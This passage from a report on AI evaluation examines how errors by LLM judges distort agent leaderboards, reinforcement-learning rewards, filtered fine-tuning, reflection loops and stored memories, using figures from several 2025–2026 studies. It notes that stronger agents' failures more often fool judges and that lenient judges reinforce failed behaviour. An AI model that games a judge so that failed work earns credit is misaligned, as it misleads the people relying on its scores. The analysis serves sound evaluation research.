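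## How judge errors affect leaderboards and training

Which judge errors matter depends on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard averages verdicts over many runs, so the order of the agents can be right even if every score is wrong. Training uses each verdict separately, so a false acceptance reinforces a failed run, and a false rejection withholds credit from a successful one.

### Re-scored web benchmarks

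Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to re-score nearly 3,000 runs from three web benchmarks. The runs came from Fara-7B and from an agent built on GPT-5. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's success rate fell from 74.6% to 37.9%, and the GPT-5 agent's fell from 90.6% to 71.0%.

| Benchmark | Fara-7B: own judge → Universal Verifier | GPT-5 agent: own judge → Universal Verifier | Gap between agents |
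|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% → 37.9% | 90.6% → 71.0% | 16 → 33 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% → 15.8% | 62.0% → 48.6% | 30 → 33 points |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% → 23.2% | 62.5% → 39.9% | 23 → 17 points |

The reference here is another judge, not a set of human labels. The Universal Verifier rejected about a third of the successes in both of its human-labelled test sets, so the re-scored rates are probably too low. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported success rate gives a rough correction:

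s = (q − F) / (R − F)

Here q is the rate the judge reports. With the error rates from the 106 Browserbase runs (R = 0.69, F = 0.08), Fara-7B's true success rate on WebVoyager would be about 49%, still far below 74.6%. The same correction gives the GPT-5 agent an impossible success rate of 103%, so these error rates can't be right for its runs.

WebVoyager's judge and the Universal Verifier both ranked the GPT-5 agent first on every benchmark, but WebVoyager's judge showed a much smaller gap between the two agents.

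### When the order survives

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes and 40% of failures, whichever agent it grades.

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 51% |
| 40% | 62% |
| 60% | 73% |

The judge's scores put the agents in the right order, but every score is too high. The 20-point gaps between agents have shrunk to 11 points, so distinguishing those gaps from chance would take roughly three times as many runs.

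The order is no longer safe if the error rates differ between agents. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the reported difference between an old and a new version of an agent into two parts:

reported difference = J · (true difference) + ΔR · p + ΔF · (1 − p)

Judge errors can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose an update lowers an agent's true success rate from 40% to 36%, but the new version's failures look more convincing, so the share of failures that the judge marks as successes rises from 30% to 40%. If the judge still recognizes 90% of true successes, the success rate it reports rises from 54% to 58%.

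### Changed rankings in AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues compared success rates according to experts, a GPT-4o judge and the benchmarks' scripted checks. Each cell below gives the three rates in that order.

| Agent | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 / 64.1 / 30.8% | 28.3 / 34.8 / 23.9% | 18.4 / 20.7 / 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 / 50.0 / 25.6% | 35.9 / 47.8 / 17.4% | 18.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% |
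| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 / 52.6 / 29.5% | 21.7 / 34.8 / 17.4% | 13.8 / 14.9 / 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 / 27.6 / 18.4% | Not tested | 9.2 / 5.8 / 3.5% |

On WebArena, the judge ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, while the experts ranked them the other way round. Out of 78 runs per agent, the judge counted 15 more successes than the experts did for Qwen, but only 6 more for GPT-4o. The judge itself ran on GPT-4o, so a bias toward its own model can't explain the difference. Neither ranking is certain, because the agents differ by only two successes in the judge's count and seven in the experts'.

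The scripted checks were no more reliable for ranking agents. They ranked Qwen first on WorkArena++, where the experts ranked it third, and Claude first on VisualWebArena, where the experts and the judge both preferred GPT-4o. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) also finds that the source of the labels changes which agent ranks first on this dataset.

### More convincing failures from stronger agents

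Li re-analysed the AgentRewardBench verdicts by comparing failures on the same tasks. All 15 evaluators, including the scripted checks, accepted Claude's failures as successes more often than other agents' failures, by 5 points on average. They accepted Llama's less often, by about 7 points. With only four agents, this pattern could be due to chance. It also had little effect on the overall rankings, because the errors favoured agents that were in fact better. Only 4 of 90 comparisons between two agents ranked the worse agent higher.

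The same pattern appeared in a larger test on software bugs. Three judges read code changes by 35 agents but couldn't run them, and each bug's test programs determined whether a change counted as correct. Among failed changes to the same code, the judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

Li then had the judges compare 20 pairs of successive versions, which gave 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge reported a clear improvement that the tests could not establish, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests detected. One change to a Claude agent lowered its measured success rate by 0.4 points, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. No judge confidently reported an improvement where the tests showed a clear decline.

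Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because the correction divides any change in the error rates by J, which was small for these judges. Labeling a sample of both versions' current runs is safer. These effects may differ in size for web or desktop agents, whose judges see more than a finished piece of code.

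Agents of similar ability are the hardest to rank. In *GAUGE* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, the rank correlation between judges' scores and database-checked results was 0.84 to 0.94 across 25 agents. Among the 11 best, it was 0.25 to 0.51. Correlations usually fall when agents differ less, but anyone choosing between the top entries on a leaderboard has to compare similar agents. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which grades office work, found most of the instability in the middle of its ranking. It also found that weaker judges gave higher scores, so a leaderboard shouldn't mix scores from different judges.

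### Which measures predict a correct ranking

Wang and colleagues tested which measures of a judge's quality predict a good leaderboard. They used 30 judges and 24 entries, where an entry is one agent's runs on one phone benchmark. They compared each judge's ranking of the entries and its reported success rates with those based on human labels. The table shows rank correlations across the 30 judges, where 0 means no relationship.

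| Measure of the judge | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

A judge's precision did not indicate how well it ranked the entries. The sub-goal method with GPT-5-mini had a precision of 92.3%, and the SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 73.3%. Both had a balanced accuracy of 79%, and their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.90 and 0.92. The stricter sub-goal judge's success rates were off by 16 points on average and the more lenient SPA-Bench judge's by 17, mostly in opposite directions.

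The correlations may make the judges look better than they are, because the researchers measured judge quality and ranking on the same 931 runs. The entries' true success rates also ranged from 14% to 89%, partly because of differences between the benchmarks rather than the agents. Even so, the choice of judge could move an entry by up to 13 places.

### Judges as rewards in reinforcement learning

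Wang and colleagues also trained a small phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, on the easier AndroidWorld tasks. They changed only the source of the reward between runs, using either the scripted checks or the simple judge with one of three models. The agent made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight.

The accuracy, false-positive rate and recall below come from human-labelled AndroidWorld runs. The success rates come from scripted checks on the trained agents. "Best" means the saved version of the agent that scored highest, and "final" means the version at the end of training.

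| Reward source | Accuracy | False-positive rate (calculated) | Recall | Best, easy tasks | Best, all tasks | Final, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted checks | 94.6% | 1% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 3% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 14% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

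More accurate rewards produced better agents. But the scripted checks had an unfair advantage because they also graded the final test. An agent trained on them learns to satisfy their definition of success, including any mistakes in it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result from scripted checks as an upper bound.

#### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each misjudged 23 of the 205 labelled runs. GPT-5.2 made 4 false acceptances and 19 false rejections, while Qwen made 18 false acceptances and 5 false rejections. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as its judge scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained with Qwen, which suggests that false acceptances hurt training more than false rejections do.

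One possible reason is that the training method reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If all eight attempts at a task fail and the judge rejects them all, their scores are equal and training reinforces nothing. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that attempt scores 1 against a group average of 1/8, and training makes the failed behaviour more likely. With independent errors at the rates above, at least one attempt would be wrongly accepted in about 23% of all-failed groups with GPT-5.2 and 71% with Qwen. If the judge wrongly rejects the only successful attempt in a group, the agent only loses a chance to learn.

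This asymmetry holds while the agent mostly fails. Once it mostly succeeds, a false rejection can give a good attempt a lower score than the others, so training discourages it. If all eight attempts fail and the judge accepts them all, the errors also do no direct harm in that group, because the scores are again equal.

Wang and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive because it depends on choosing the best saved version of each agent. Someone without scripted checks couldn't have made that choice the same way. At the end of training, the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks. The 2.7-point lead amounts to 5 of 183 test attempts. The reported computing time also suggests a single training run per reward source, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

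### Fine-tuning on accepted runs

In filtered fine-tuning, an agent attempts many tasks, a judge or script selects the runs that appear successful, and a model learns to imitate them. False rejections discard usable data, but more attempts can replace it. False acceptances put failed runs into the training set, and collecting more data with the same judge won't reduce their share.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 as such a filter, and it kept 2,871 of 4,413 generated runs. On a sample of 100, its verdicts matched GPT-6 Sol's 91% of the time. The two models may make the same mistakes, so this check can't show how many of the accepted runs had failed.

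Most steps in a failed run may still be useful. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 failed runs and classified at most 24% of their steps as mistakes. If 30% of the runs in a training set were such failures and all runs were equally long, their mistakes would make up at most about 7% of all steps. But a count of steps can understate the harm. The agent that left the cereal in the cart made one crucial mistake by stopping there, and a model trained on that run would learn to do the same.

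These figures don't measure how much false acceptances lower a fine-tuned agent's success rate. Measuring this would require training agents on the same pool of runs filtered in different ways, as in the AndroidWorld experiment.

### Agents that reflect and try again

An agent can also learn from a verdict without any change to its model. Andrade and colleagues tested this on VisualWebArena with the Reflexion method. After each attempt, a judge evaluated the run, and the agent wrote a reflection to use in its next attempt.

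| Source of the verdict | Largest gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| Scripted checks | 21 points |
| Ordinary judge | Almost none |
| Judge with self-grounded verification | 10.4 points |

The ordinary judge accepted about half of the failed runs, so the agent got no signal to change its approach in those cases. Self-grounded verification caught more failures and recovered about half of the possible gain.

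Extra attempts alone may explain part of the 21 points. The agent initially succeeded on about 43% of tasks. If it retried only the tasks that the checks marked as failed, a one-in-seven chance of success per retry would produce the same gain over three rounds, even if the reflections didn't help. When a judge accepts a failed attempt, the agent doesn't retry the task, much as Voyager's critic could end a task by accepting a faulty program.

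Andrade and colleagues also had judges give feedback while the agent was still working. On VisualWebArena, the agent's success rate was 45% without a judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with self-grounded verification. On OSWorld, the corresponding rates were 22%, 24% and 27%.

False rejections did little harm in this setting. The stricter judge wrongly rejected the agent's work in 7.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks, but the agent usually checked it and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. The main drawback was the extra computation, since the agent and judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

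### Errors stored in memory

Some agents save past runs, or lessons from them, and consult them on later tasks. A false acceptance can then affect many runs. *MemGuard* (2026) traced 22 wrongly accepted memories that had passed its other safeguards. The agent later retrieved 18 of them, 12 influenced an action, and 6 were associated with a failed task, though those tasks might have failed anyway.

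A judge that scores a wrong memory too highly can make that memory more influential. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that retrieves a memory with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the memory's stored score and T controls how strongly scores affect retrieval. If T is 0.5 and a judge gives a wrong memory 0.8 instead of 0, the memory's weight rises about fivefold. Even if the system ignores scores when it retrieves memories, the agent may trust a high-scoring memory more.

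In one test, an agent that writes database queries answered 52.4% of questions correctly without a memory and 54.0% with a memory of runs it had graded itself. Lowering suspicious scores raised this to 56.9%. The inflated scores had therefore reduced the benefit of having a memory. Having a stronger model grade the memories again did not reliably fix this, because its errors still overlapped with the original ones.

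*ReasoningBank* (2025), a memory system for web agents, reports that its results were robust when the researchers simulated judges of different accuracy, although perfect labels worked best. It stores lessons from failures as well as successes, so it can still learn from a run the judge rejects. Simulated errors may also be less harmful than a real judge's, which tend to recur on runs that look finished.

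Later results cast doubt on how much such memories help. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compared ReasoningBank with a plain agent on four WebArena sites. The plain agent had a higher average success rate with all three models tested, including 44.8% against 39.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. However, the plain agent was allowed 15 steps per task instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from bad memories.
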